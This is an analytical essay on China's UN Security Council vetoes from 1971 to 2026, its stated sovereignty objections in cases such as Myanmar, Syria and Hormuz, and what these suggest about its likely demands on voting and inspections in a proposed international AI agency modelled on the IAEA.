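# China's Security Council vetoes and sovereignty doctrine, and what they suggest about its demands in an international AI agency

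## What is the Security Council veto, and what would an AI agency have to decide?

The Security Council is the United Nations body with the main responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats, and each has a veto, the power to defeat a resolution by voting against it. The other ten serve two-year terms, and none of them can block a resolution alone.

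China's Security Council vetoes, and its ambassadors' speeches explaining them, are a long public record of what Beijing will and will not let an international body do. Governments, companies and researchers are now discussing an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI), and China would have a large say in its rules. Whether the record helps predict China's demands depends partly on how closely the agency would resemble the Council.

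### How the Council votes

The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* gives the text of Article 27 of the UN Charter, which sets the Security Council's voting rule. Each member has one vote. A procedural decision, such as adding an item to the agenda, needs nine votes in favour from any members. Every other decision needs nine votes in favour "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". China can therefore block a non-procedural draft that the other fourteen members support. A draft with only eight votes in favour fails anyway, so a permanent member's vote against it is not, strictly speaking, a veto.

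A permanent member can abstain without blocking a draft, although "concurring votes", read literally, would mean five votes in favour. The Council settled on this looser reading early. *Article 27*, a United Nations study of the Council's first years, counts 64 apparently non-procedural decisions between 1946 and 1954 that passed while at least one permanent member abstained. Some elected members doubted that this was legal, but all five permanent members accepted it. In 2020, resolution 2504 passed with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website on the Council's rules. A permanent member that dislikes a draft can therefore either veto it or let it through without approving it, and a count of China's vetoes leaves out the second kind of decision.

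The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, so no permanent member can stop the Council from discussing a subject. But members may disagree about whether a proposal is procedural, and in 1945 the great powers agreed that the veto would apply to that question too. In May 1948 the Council debated a proposal to set up a fact-finding body on events in Czechoslovakia. Eight members considered the proposal procedural and two did not. One of the two was a permanent member, so the Council's president ruled that the veto applied. Six members then voted to overrule him, one short of the seven needed at the time. An AI agency with different rules for technical and political matters would face the same difficulty, and the power to decide which matters are technical could give a member nearly as much control as a veto.

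### Why the veto exists, and how Beijing came to hold it

The great powers would not found the UN without a veto. In its predecessor, the League of Nations, every member of the governing council could block most decisions, and the United States never joined. The new rule took the individual veto away from small states and kept it for the countries whose armies would have to enforce the Council's decisions. The four governments that sponsored the founding conference in San Francisco said in a joint statement that permanent members "could not be expected" to take on a duty to act, in so serious a matter, because of a decision they had not agreed to. Smaller states objected that this broke the principle of sovereign equality. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the research group Security Council Report, describes how the American senator Tom Connally answered them. He told the delegates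 they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up his own copy.

The China that sponsored the conference was the Republic of China, whose government moved to Taiwan in 1949 after losing the civil war and kept the UN seat for another two decades. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, gave the seat to the People's Republic. Resolution 2758 passed by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* (1971) to the Security Council. Beijing inherited a veto it had not negotiated, and by the end of 2025 it had cast twenty vetoes.

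### What people mean by an AI agency

No international body has the power to inspect AI developers, although China founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Proposals for an agency differ widely. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) propose a body that would gather evidence, support common safety tests and help governments build expertise, but would not license every model. A coalition of willing states could start it without waiting for the United States and China. OpenAI has backed a body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, describes a more intrusive agency, whose staff would know where the largest data centres are and could inspect them on site.

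Political conditions for an international AI agency are currently poor. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that during the September 2026 UN meetings, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), it is the most often cited model for international AI governance. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would give an AI agency the same three tasks as the IAEA: setting safety standards, monitoring and inspecting, and spreading the technology's benefits.

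The Statute of the IAEA, which dates from 1956, divides the work among four groups of people:

- The General Conference brings together all member states once a year, with one vote each.
- The Board of Governors runs the agency between those meetings. It has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates some of them as the most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22.
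- The secretariat is the permanent staff, under a Director General.
- The inspectors belong to that staff. They visit sites and report any violation to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board.

No state has a veto in the IAEA's General Conference or Board of Governors, but a technologically advanced state gets a Board seat that is hard to take away. When the Board designated members in June 2026, the European Union (2026) called Russia's conduct as a designated member unacceptable because Russia had violated another member's sovereignty, though it conceded that the decision followed the Statute. China is also on the Board for 2025–2026 (IAEA, 2025) and has one vote. If all 35 members vote, 18 can pass an ordinary decision and 12 can block the budget, which needs a two-thirds majority.

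Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* contains the objection that AI capabilities offer nothing similar to measure. Belfield replies that a trained model may be intangible, but training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, which inspectors can find. He concedes that his case weakens if progress stops depending on computing power. Inspectors would then have to look less at buildings and more at code and models, which bears on sovereignty because governments and companies guard code and models more closely.

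### The decisions an agency would take

An AI agency with inspectors would have to make at least nine kinds of decisions, and the IAEA has rules for all but one of them.

| Decision | What an AI agency would settle | Rule in the IAEA Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Which states may join | The Board recommends and the Conference approves, by simple majority |
| Standards | Which tests developers must run, or how large a training run must be before oversight begins | Simple majority in the Board, but the standards bind a state only where it uses the agency's help or asks for them |
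| Budget | How much the agency spends and who pays | Two thirds in the Board, then two thirds in the Conference |
| Choice of head | Who directs the staff | The Board appoints and the Conference approves, for four years |
| Routine monitoring | Which data centres report regularly and receive scheduled visits | The state first agrees to safeguards; inspectors then have access "at all times" |
| Challenge inspection | Whether inspectors go at short notice to a site that another state finds suspicious | None |
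| Finding of violation | Whether a state has broken the rules | Simple majority in the Board |
| Penalties | What the state then loses | The Board can cut off assistance by simple majority; the Conference can suspend membership rights by two thirds |
| Amendments | Whether to change the founding treaty | Two thirds in the Conference, then acceptance by two thirds of all members |

Two of these rules matter especially for a permanent member of the Security Council. An IAEA amendment that passes both stages binds every member, including those that voted against it, and a state that cannot accept the change can only leave. In practice, the second stage can delay an amendment for decades. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history of the Board's composition, notes that an amendment from negotiations that ended in 1999 had still not taken effect in 2026.

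The other rule requires the Board to report any violation it finds to the Security Council, because the IAEA itself can do little more than withdraw its help and suspend the offender. China can therefore lose the vote in the Board and still veto any sanctions the Council then considers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) includes a plan to copy this step for AI, with serious violations going to a separate enforcement body. If that body were the Security Council, China would have a veto over the harshest penalties without having to ask for one.

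Other designs put the veto inside the agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The United States and China would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would approve challenge inspections, adopt the budget and appoint the head of the technical staff. Both would have to agree to each of these decisions, so either could refuse an inspection on its own soil. Each could also veto the technical staff's decisions, though the head could make urgent changes to some limits for thirty days without approval. Scher and colleagues say the arrangement reflects where power over AI lies. Their draft shows what some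 outsiders think China would need in order to join, which is weaker evidence of China's demands than any agreement it has signed.

A state may care more about some of the nine decisions than others. Suppose that China loses two votes in an AI agency, both by 20 to 15. In the first, the majority requires developers to test new models for their ability to help someone make a biological weapon. China thinks the test is badly designed, but its own regulator will apply it, the cost is modest, and the agency can revise the test next year. In the second, the majority sends inspectors within days to a data centre that Chinese companies share with the armed forces. A later vote cannot undo what the inspectors learn there, and their report may lead to penalties. A government could accept the first defeat but leave the agency over the second.

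The sponsors of the San Francisco conference reasoned similarly. They wanted the veto to cover investigations as well as the use of force, because they thought an investigation could begin a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement. The wider history of voting rules also fits this reasoning. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that its author calls rough, traces majority voting to the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, where states gave up their vetoes because the unions had so little authority. The strictest rules in the review usually concern money, security and amendments.

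The line between standards and security is less clear in AI. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a limit that many recent models already exceed. This technical threshold could matter more than any inspection to a country trying to catch up with the leader. A government that accepts majority votes on testing methods might well insist on a veto over that limit.

The Security Council record is therefore more relevant to some of these decisions than to others. Most of what the Council votes on resembles the lower half of the table: investigations, findings against a named state, and penalties. It seldom sets technical standards. China also inherited its Council veto, whereas it would have to negotiate for one in a new agency, and it already belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency, where it has no veto. These differences may limit how much we can infer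 from China's conduct in the Council about what it would ask for in an AI agency.

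## How often has China used its veto, and when did the pattern change?

The People's Republic of China vetoed four proposals between October 1971, when it took over China's seat, and the end of 2006. Since January 2007 it has vetoed at least eighteen, two of them in 2026. Russia also voted against all eighteen.

### The count

The fullest list is SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025), a table that Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws keep as a supplement to their handbook on the Council. It shows 21 vetoes for the China seat, and there were no more in the last months of 2025. Beijing cast all but one of them, the exception being the Taipei government's veto in December 1955 to keep Mongolia out of the UN. The UN's own record, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list, has only 19 entries for China because it omits the Mongolia vote and an amendment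 that China and the Soviet Union defeated in September 1972.

The dates in the Sievers and Daws table show that China has cast sixteen of its twenty vetoes since 2007 and cast four before then. It cast three of those four alone and the other, in 1972, with the Soviet Union. Security Council Report's study of the veto uses the table as its source but incorrectly counts fifteen vetoes since 2007 and five before. It also says that China cast all five alone, although it describes the 1972 vote with the Soviet Union a few paragraphs earlier.

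China cast two more vetoes in 2026, according to news reports, bringing its total to at least 22. On 7 April, China and Russia blocked a draft resolution on the safety of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz (UN News, *Security Council*). On 17 September, they blocked an American draft that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring UN sanctions on Iran (Lederer 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*).

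| Date | Subject | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | Who else voted no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 1972 | Admission of Bangladesh | 11–1–3 | Nobody |
| 10 September 1972 | Amendment to a draft on the Middle East | 9–6–0 | Soviet Union, Guinea, Somalia, Sudan, Yugoslavia |
| 10 January 1997 | Guatemala | 14–1–0 | Nobody |
| 25 February 1999 | Macedonia | 13–1–1 | Nobody |
| 12 January 2007 | Myanmar | 9–3–3 | Russia, South Africa |
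| 11 July 2008 | Zimbabwe | 9–5–1 | Russia, Libya, South Africa, Viet Nam |
| 4 October 2011 | Syria | 9–2–4 | Russia |
| 4 February 2012 | Syria | 13–2–0 | Russia |
| 19 July 2012 | Syria | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 22 May 2014 | Syria | 13–2–0 | Russia |
| 5 December 2016 | Syria | 11–3–1 | Russia, Venezuela |
| 28 February 2017 | Syria | 9–3–3 | Russia, Bolivia |
| 28 February 2019 | Venezuela | 9–3–3 | Russia, South Africa |
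| 19 September 2019 | Syria | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 20 December 2019 | Syria | 13–2–0 | Russia |
| 7 July 2020 | Syria | 13–2–0 | Russia |
| 10 July 2020 | Syria | 13–2–0 | Russia |
| 26 May 2022 | North Korea | 13–2–0 | Russia |
| 25 October 2023 | Israel and Gaza | 10–3–2 | Russia, United Arab Emirates |
| 22 March 2024 | Israel and Gaza | 11–3–1 | Russia, Algeria |
| 7 April 2026 | Strait of Hormuz | 11–2–2 | Russia |
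| 17 September 2026 | Experts on Iran sanctions | 11–2–2 | Russia |

Five of the eighteen drafts since 2007 had exactly nine votes in favour, so one fewer would have defeated them without a veto. Every member except China and Russia supported six other drafts. At least one elected member joined China and Russia in voting no on seven drafts, and South Africa did so three times.

### Four vetoes in 35 years

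China cast its first veto ten months after taking the seat, blocking Bangladesh's application to join the UN. Bangladesh had broken away from Pakistan, a Chinese ally, in a war the year before. It became a member two years after the veto. China's next veto, in September 1972, blocked an amendment to a draft resolution on fighting in the Middle East, and the United States vetoed the draft itself the same day. The Soviet Union also voted against the amendment, but it and China were bitter rivals at the time, so their shared vote doesn't indicate an alliance.

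China then went more than 24 years without casting a veto, and sometimes refused to vote at all. The SCProcedure table covers only vetoed proposals, and even among these, China did not take part in five votes between 1973 and 1980.

China cast its two vetoes of the 1990s over Taiwan, although both drafts were about peacekeeping. The first of these drafts would have sent military observers to check the ceasefire in Guatemala, where the government and guerrillas had signed a peace agreement in December 1996. Guatemala had diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of Beijing and had invited Taiwanese representatives to the signing. On 10 January 1997, China voted against the mission and the other fourteen members voted for it. Ten days later, after talks with Guatemala, China let the Council send 155 observers.

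The UN had stationed about a thousand troops in Macedonia to keep the Yugoslav wars from spreading. Macedonia recognised Taiwan in January 1999. Beijing broke off relations in February and vetoed the extension of the mission later that month, while Russia abstained. China's ambassador argued that the country was stable and no longer needed the troops. Four weeks later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, and hundreds of thousands of refugees from Kosovo crossed into Macedonia. The ambassador's argument did not mention Taiwan, but the timing strongly suggests that Taiwan was the reason for the veto. China's explanations of its later votes may also leave out its main motive.

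These two votes are also the last in which China blocked a draft resolution that would otherwise have passed. They show that China will stand alone against nearly the whole Council over Taiwan, even when the resolution concerns a ceasefire in Central America. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an AI agency would have to decide early how to deal with the island.

### Joint vetoes since 2007

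China's veto of a draft resolution on Myanmar in January 2007 broke with this pattern. It was China's first veto since 1972 that was unrelated to Taiwan, and its first joint veto with Moscow since that year. The two countries vetoed a draft on Zimbabwe eighteen months later. China then cast no vetoes in 2009 or 2010, and began using the veto much more often only in 2011, over the civil war in Syria.

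Syria accounts for ten of the eighteen vetoes. China cast the other eight over just under twenty years, or about one every two and a half years, compared with about one every nine years before 2007. Its vetoes therefore became more frequent even without Syria, but the increase is smaller than when Syria is included. They were also unevenly spread. China cast four, all on Syria, in less than ten months between September 2019 and July 2020, and none in seven of the years since 2007.

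Because Russia also voted against each of these drafts, all eighteen would have failed if China had abstained. Russia might have hesitated to veto some of them alone, but probably not many, since it cast 22 vetoes without China between 2007 and 2025. China has not cast a veto without Russia since 1999. This limits what we can infer from the recent record about an AI agency in which China's vote would be decisive. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, for example, only the United States and China would have a veto at first, so China would have to block proposals by itself. It has done that in the Council only over Bangladesh and Taiwan.

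### Comparison with the other permanent members

China has used the veto less than any other permanent member except France. Most of its gap with the United States and Russia arose before 2007, as the dates in the SCProcedure table show.

| Permanent member | 1946 to October 1971 | October 1971 to 2006 | 2007 to 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 103 | 14 | 38 | 155 |
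| United States | 1 | 81 | 12 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 1 (Taipei) | 4 | 16 | 21 |
| France | 4 | 14 | 0 | 18 |

Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, count 60 vetoes that kept countries out of the UN, 51 of them cast by the Soviet Union. These had little to do with war and peace. Without membership votes, the totals are 104 for the Soviet Union and Russia, 87 for the United States and 19 for China.

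In its first 35 years holding China's seat, Beijing cast one veto for every twenty cast by the United States. From 2007 to 2025, it cast more than the United States. Eight of the twelve American vetoes in those years came after the Gaza war began in October 2023, and all eight concerned Israel and the Palestinians. Britain and France last used the veto in December 1989.

Vetoes defeated 50 proposals between 2007 and 2025. China voted against 16 of them, abstained on 20 and voted in favour of 14. It supported all 12 that the United States vetoed. Russia alone vetoed 22, and China abstained on 20 of these and supported two, a 2024 draft on Sudan and a 2025 amendment to a draft on Ukraine.

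It probably did so again on 30 October 2026, when Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco controls and an independence movement claims. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that only Russia vetoed it. *Sáhara Occidental* (Observer, 2026), an article on a Spanish website that campaigns for the territory's independence, lists China among three members that abstained. China did not vote against the draft even though, according to the article, its representative complained that the text pushed one side towards an outcome fixed in advance and that members had too little time to negotiate.

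### Did China move closer to Russia?

China did not join a growing share of Russia's vetoes as relations between the two countries improved. This suggests that closer ties were not the main cause of their eighteen joint vetoes in a row.

| Years | Russian vetoes | China also voted no | China abstained | China voted in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2014 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2015–2018 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
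| 2019–2020 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021–2025 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 2 |

Other ways of dividing the years make the swings less sharp, but the share of Russia's vetoes that China joined still does not rise. China joined seven of Russia's twelve vetoes up to the end of 2016 and nine of the 26 after that. After the two governments declared in February 2022 that their friendship had "no limits", China joined three of Russia's thirteen vetoes through the end of 2025.

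China has also left Russia to cast the only veto on seven proposals about Georgia or Ukraine, including one to create a tribunal for the shooting down of a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine. China abstained on six of these proposals and voted for the other.

Western Sahara is a small test of whether China follows when Russia hardens its position. The United Nations' *10030th Meeting (PM)* (2025) records that in October 2025 both countries abstained on a resolution that treated Morocco's autonomy plan as a basis for talks, and that the resolution passed. A year later, the American draft favoured Morocco more. Russia vetoed it, while China, if the campaign website is right, abstained again.

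China seems to veto only alongside Russia, at least when Taiwan is not involved, but it often doesn't join Russia's vetoes. The voting record doesn't show why. China may want to avoid the criticism that comes with blocking a popular draft alone, or it may see no need to cast its own veto when Russia is going to block a draft anyway. In the second case, China's opposition to intrusive measures would be broader than its veto count suggests.

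### Did China have more to protect abroad?

Chinese trade, lending and investment abroad grew greatly after 2000, and several of the vetoes protected governments with close economic ties to Beijing. Myanmar is a neighbour, and Venezuela owed China large sums. This explanation also fits the lack of vetoes in earlier decades, when China had few interests outside Asia.

Economic interests explain the rest of the table much less well. China had only modest business in Syria, the subject of more than half of its joint vetoes. Its state companies had invested heavily in Sudanese oil, yet it has never vetoed a draft on Sudan. The timing also fits poorly, because China's foreign interests grew fairly steadily while its vetoes came in bursts. China may have protected its interests in Sudan before the vote, by getting sponsors to weaken drafts, but that would still make economic interests a poor guide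 to which drafts it vetoes.

The Hormuz veto is the hardest to explain by China's trade. UN News describes the strait as largely closed to global trade at the time. Much of China's imported oil normally passes through it, and the draft's sponsors included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, two of China's suppliers. China therefore had good commercial reasons to support the draft, or at least to abstain. Beijing may have thought the draft would not reopen the strait, or it may have put its relations with Iran first.

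### Did Libya change China's mind?

In March 2011 China abstained on a resolution that allowed the use of force to protect civilians in Libya, and the NATO-led campaign that followed helped overthrow the Libyan government. China cast its first veto on Syria less than seven months later. Beijing may have concluded from Libya that abstaining could lead to a change of government, which would have given it a reason to vote no on Syria.

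The early Syria votes support this account. China joined each of Russia's first four vetoes on Syria, between October 2011 and May 2014. It joined only six of the next fourteen, and from April 2017 to April 2018 it abstained five times in a row. China may have feared another Libya most while the Syrian government looked likely to fall, although the later drafts also contained different demands.

China vetoed drafts on Myanmar and Zimbabwe before the Libyan conflict, so Libya cannot explain those vetoes. They suggest that Beijing already objected to some kinds of Council action, and that Libya made it more willing to act on the objection. The votes alone are not enough to separate the effect of Libya from that of the Syrian war, because the two conflicts began within weeks of each other. Without the war in Syria, China would have had far fewer drafts to veto.

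### Did sponsors force votes they expected to lose?

A permanent member can veto a draft resolution only if it comes to a vote. Diplomats usually negotiate drafts in private first, and for much of the Council's history sponsors often dropped those that faced a certain veto. Sievers and Daws observe that divisive votes have become much more common since 2000, and especially since 2010. They attribute this partly to more polarising subjects and partly to members being less willing to hide the Council's divisions from the public.

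Security Council Report counts 30 vetoed drafts in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 and 37 in the ten years from 2015 to 2024. Russian and American vetoes increased as well as Chinese ones, so at least part of the change came from the Council rather than from Beijing. Sponsors have also gained something from having a draft vetoed since 2022, when the General Assembly decided to hold a debate within ten working days of every veto. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) covers one such debate, in which China had to defend its September veto before the whole UN membership.

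Sponsors' expectations are harder to establish. China and Russia vetoed one draft on Syria on 7 July 2020 and another on 10 July. The sponsors of the second draft had good reason to expect a veto, but they might have hoped that a revised text would win an abstention. Non-Western governments also press for such votes. Bahrain and five other Arab states sponsored the Hormuz draft.

Russia also proposes drafts that have no chance of passing. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the United States had vetoed a Russian draft on the fighting in the Middle East in 2026, but the draft had only four votes in favour. A Russian draft on Western Sahara in October 2026 won three, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). Neither American vote counts as a veto, because neither draft had the nine votes needed to pass. A count of vetoes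 therefore leaves out many hopeless Russian drafts, which usually fall short of nine votes, but includes those from Western and Arab states that reach nine.

Forced votes help explain why China has had more drafts to veto, but a sponsor cannot make China veto a draft rather than abstain. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and China abstained. In September 2026 Russia and China both vetoed the renewal of a similar panel for Iran. Russia vetoed both renewals, so China must have changed its vote because of what the drafts asked for, the countries they concerned or the events around them.

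## What was China objecting to in Myanmar, Syria and later cases?

China has given several different reasons for its eighteen vetoes since 2007. Sometimes it argued that the Council should not be considering the subject at all. At other times it accepted that the Council could consider the subject but objected to a particular measure, such as sanctions or a court referral, or to a draft that it said blamed only one side. The founders of an AI agency could design it to avoid some of these objections more easily than others.

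### Myanmar, Zimbabwe and Venezuela

In January 2007, China vetoed a draft resolution on Myanmar, written by the United States and Britain, that contained no penalties. The draft, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Myanmar* (2007), called on the military government to stop attacking civilians in ethnic minority regions, begin a political dialogue and release all political prisoners, including the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi. The Secretary-General would have reported back within six months.

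China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, objected to the Council dealing with Myanmar at all, according to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *5619th meeting* (2007). He said Myanmar had serious problems with refugees, child labour, HIV/AIDS, human rights and drugs, but that these were mainly its internal affair and did not threaten international peace. Its immediate neighbours, he said, agreed. Many other countries had similar problems, and if these were enough to put a country on the Council's agenda, he argued, the Council might have to consider the situation in all 191 other UN members. He also thought a resolution would hinder the other UN bodies already discussing Myanmar.

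China accepted UN involvement that Myanmar had agreed to and that carried no orders from the Council. It supported the visits of the Secretary-General's envoy, who had gone there at the government's invitation, and wanted the Secretary-General to appoint a special representative soon.

The British ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, agreed that the dispute was "one of competence", meaning whether the Council had the right to act. The draft's supporters argued that Myanmar's problems crossed its borders. The United States pointed to refugees, drug trafficking and disease, and France to fighting that had driven people into Thailand. Among the elected members, Panama voted for the draft even though it agreed with Myanmar's neighbours that the country was not a threat to international peace. Indonesia called Myanmar an international issue but abstained, partly because it doubted that the Council was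 the right body.

China had lost an earlier vote on the question. In September 2006 the Council put Myanmar on its agenda by ten votes to four, with one abstention. China voted against but could not veto the decision because it was procedural. A similar dispute could arise in an AI agency over whether a government's supervision of its own developers concerns other countries. It would be easier to argue that harm crosses borders for an AI model that anyone can download than it was for Myanmar's political prisoners.

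China made the same objection to a stronger draft on Zimbabwe in July 2008. After a violent presidential election, its sponsors proposed an arms embargo, and travel bans and asset freezes for President Robert Mugabe and thirteen associates. They argued that the violence endangered the region. China answered that the crisis was still an internal matter and that sanctions would disrupt the talks South Africa was mediating.

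The American draft resolution on Venezuela in February 2019 called for a new presidential election and free entry for humanitarian aid. China objected to outside interference and to the use of aid for political ends. The United States replied that Venezuela's government was keeping food and medicine from its people.

### Condemnation and threatened sanctions in Syria

Syrian security forces began shooting protesters in March 2011, and European members of the Council spent months negotiating a response. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria's Crackdown* (2011), the draft that came to a vote that October condemned the government's human rights violations and demanded that it stop using force against civilians. After 30 days the Council would have considered its options, including measures under Article 41 of the Charter, which covers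 sanctions and other steps short of force.

Britain's ambassador, Mark Lyall Grant, listed the sponsors' concessions. They had removed immediate sanctions, called on all sides to reject violence and cited Article 41 to make clear that any further measures would be non-military. China's ambassador, Li Baodong, replied that sanctions might make matters worse. VietNamNet's *Russia, China veto UN draft resolution on Syria* quotes him as saying that further Council action should depend above all on the Charter and "the principle of non-interference".

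Russia's ambassador spoke at length about the NATO campaign in Libya, but the UN's summary of Li's speech does not mention Libya. The case that Libya changed China's voting therefore rests more on timing and on what Russia said than on China's own explanation in 2011. Li came closer to the subject a few months later when, according to Beijing Review (2012), he told the Council that China firmly opposed the use of force in Syria and any attempt to push through "regime change".

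The next draft, in February 2012, supported an Arab League peace plan. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012), the draft demanded that the government withdraw its forces from the cities, release people it had detained arbitrarily and allow peaceful demonstrations. It contained no sanctions. As part of its plan, the League had asked President Bashar al-Assad to hand power to his deputy. The draft did not repeat that request, but it endorsed the plan.

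All thirteen other members voted in favour, including India and South Africa, which had abstained in October. Li said the draft put "undue emphasis" on pressuring the Syrian government and that the sponsors should not have forced a vote while members were seriously divided. Portugal's ambassador replied that the text did not call for regime change or allow force or sanctions.

In the Myanmar debate, China relied on neighbouring countries' opinion that the Council should not act. Over Syria, the regional organisation asked the Council to act, and China vetoed the draft anyway. In 2026 it again vetoed a draft when the Gulf states wanted the Council to act. China seems to cite regional opinion when it helps its case, but not to change its vote when the region disagrees.

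The UN had unarmed observers in Syria in July 2012. According to the United Nations, the draft China vetoed that month would have extended their mission and threatened sanctions if the violence did not stop. China complained that the text put pressure on only one party. After the veto, Britain proposed a separate text to extend the mission, according to Security Council Report's *Possible Extension of UNSMIS* (2012). The Council unanimously adopted a 30-day extension the next day. China was therefore willing to keep observers in Syria, but not to tie their mission to an automatic path to sanctions.

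### A court, chemical weapons and ceasefires

In May 2014 France proposed referring Syria to the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. Syria had never joined the court, so the court could investigate only if the Council asked it to. The referral would have covered crimes by rebels as well as the government. China argued that prosecutions should respect a country's judicial sovereignty and that a referral would damage the peace talks. It also said that it was not a member of the court and had reservations about such referrals, although it had voted to refer Libya in 2011.

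The decision on the February 2017 draft on chemical weapons resembles one that an AI agency might have to take. In 2015 China had joined a unanimous vote to create a team of investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons that would identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team concluded that government forces had used chlorine in three attacks and that Islamic State had used mustard gas in another. In the 2017 draft, Britain, France and the United States then proposed sanctions on Syrian officials and organisations and a ban on supplying helicopters to the government.

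China vetoed the draft, saying the investigation was still going on and it was too early for final conclusions. The sponsors replied that the investigators had already identified the culprits. China had accepted the investigation but would not accept its findings as a basis for punishment. An AI agency could meet the same resistance if its inspectors reported a violation and its members then had to vote on a penalty, especially if the inspectors relied on disputed technical evidence.

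China raised narrower complaints about two proposed ceasefires. In December 2016 Egypt, New Zealand and Spain called for a seven-day truce in Aleppo, a city that government forces were about to retake. China said the sponsors had rushed to a vote while members still disagreed. In September 2019 Belgium, Germany and Kuwait proposed a ceasefire in Idlib, the last large area in rebel hands. China said their draft did not deal properly with terrorist groups there. The sponsors answered that fighting terrorism did not free anyone from the duty to protect civilians.

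### Aid without the government's consent

China's last three vetoes on Syria concerned aid convoys. Since 2014 the Council had let the UN bring aid into rebel-held areas from neighbouring countries without the Syrian government's permission. China had voted for this arrangement, but the Council had to renew it regularly, and China or Russia could block each renewal.

The December 2019 draft would have kept three border crossings open for a year, two from Turkey and one from Iraq. On 7 July 2020 Belgium and Germany proposed keeping only the two Turkish crossings open for a year, and on 10 July they offered six months instead. China argued that cross-border aid was an exceptional measure, that it had to respect Syrian sovereignty and that more aid should go through Damascus. It also blamed Western sanctions for the shortages. The sponsors replied that aid from Damascus did not reach the north-west,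 where millions of people depended on the crossings.

China abstained on the compromises that followed, which cut the crossings from four to two in January 2020 and to one in July. Russia led this bargaining, so the outcome reflects the joint vetoes rather than China's alone. It still shows that a temporary mandate gives an opponent repeated chances to shrink a programme without openly demanding its end.

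### North Korea and Gaza

In May 2022, China vetoed a draft resolution that would have tightened UN sanctions on North Korea, including the limits on oil, after the country resumed tests of intercontinental missiles. China argued that more sanctions would raise tensions and hurt ordinary people, and that the United States should offer concessions to restart talks. Non-interference does not explain this veto. China had voted for every round of UN sanctions on North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes since 2006, so it had long accepted that the Council could act on them. In 2017 it had also voted for the Council's promise, which the United States now cited, to restrict oil further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile.

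China objected that two American drafts on Gaza demanded too little. The October 2023 draft condemned the attack by Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, and called for pauses in the fighting for aid. China called it unbalanced because it did not demand a ceasefire. The March 2024 draft called a ceasefire "imperative", but China said it did not clearly demand one and tied a ceasefire to negotiations over hostages. The United States replied that its opponents were putting politics ahead of a deal that could free the hostages and stop the fighting. Three days later, China voted for a resolution that demanded an immediate ceasefire.

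### The Strait of Hormuz

China abstained on one resolution about the 2026 Iran war before it vetoed another. After American and Israeli forces attacked Iran, Iran struck its Gulf neighbours and obstructed shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. On 11 March the Council passed a resolution condemning Iran's attacks by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. According to PBS's *Russia and China veto watered down UN resolution*, it also condemned Iran's actions in the strait. Li (2026), in *China abstains on UN move against Tehran*, reports that China considered the text unbalanced and complained that it did not adequately include China's revisions.

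The Gulf states then sought help for shipping. China Daily (2026) reports that an early version of their new draft would have authorised "all necessary means", the UN's usual phrase for military force. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against this, and the sponsors weakened the text. According to UN News, in the version put to a vote on 7 April, the Council only encouraged interested countries to coordinate defensive efforts, including escorts for merchant ships. It also demanded that Iran stop attacking ships and obstructing navigation.

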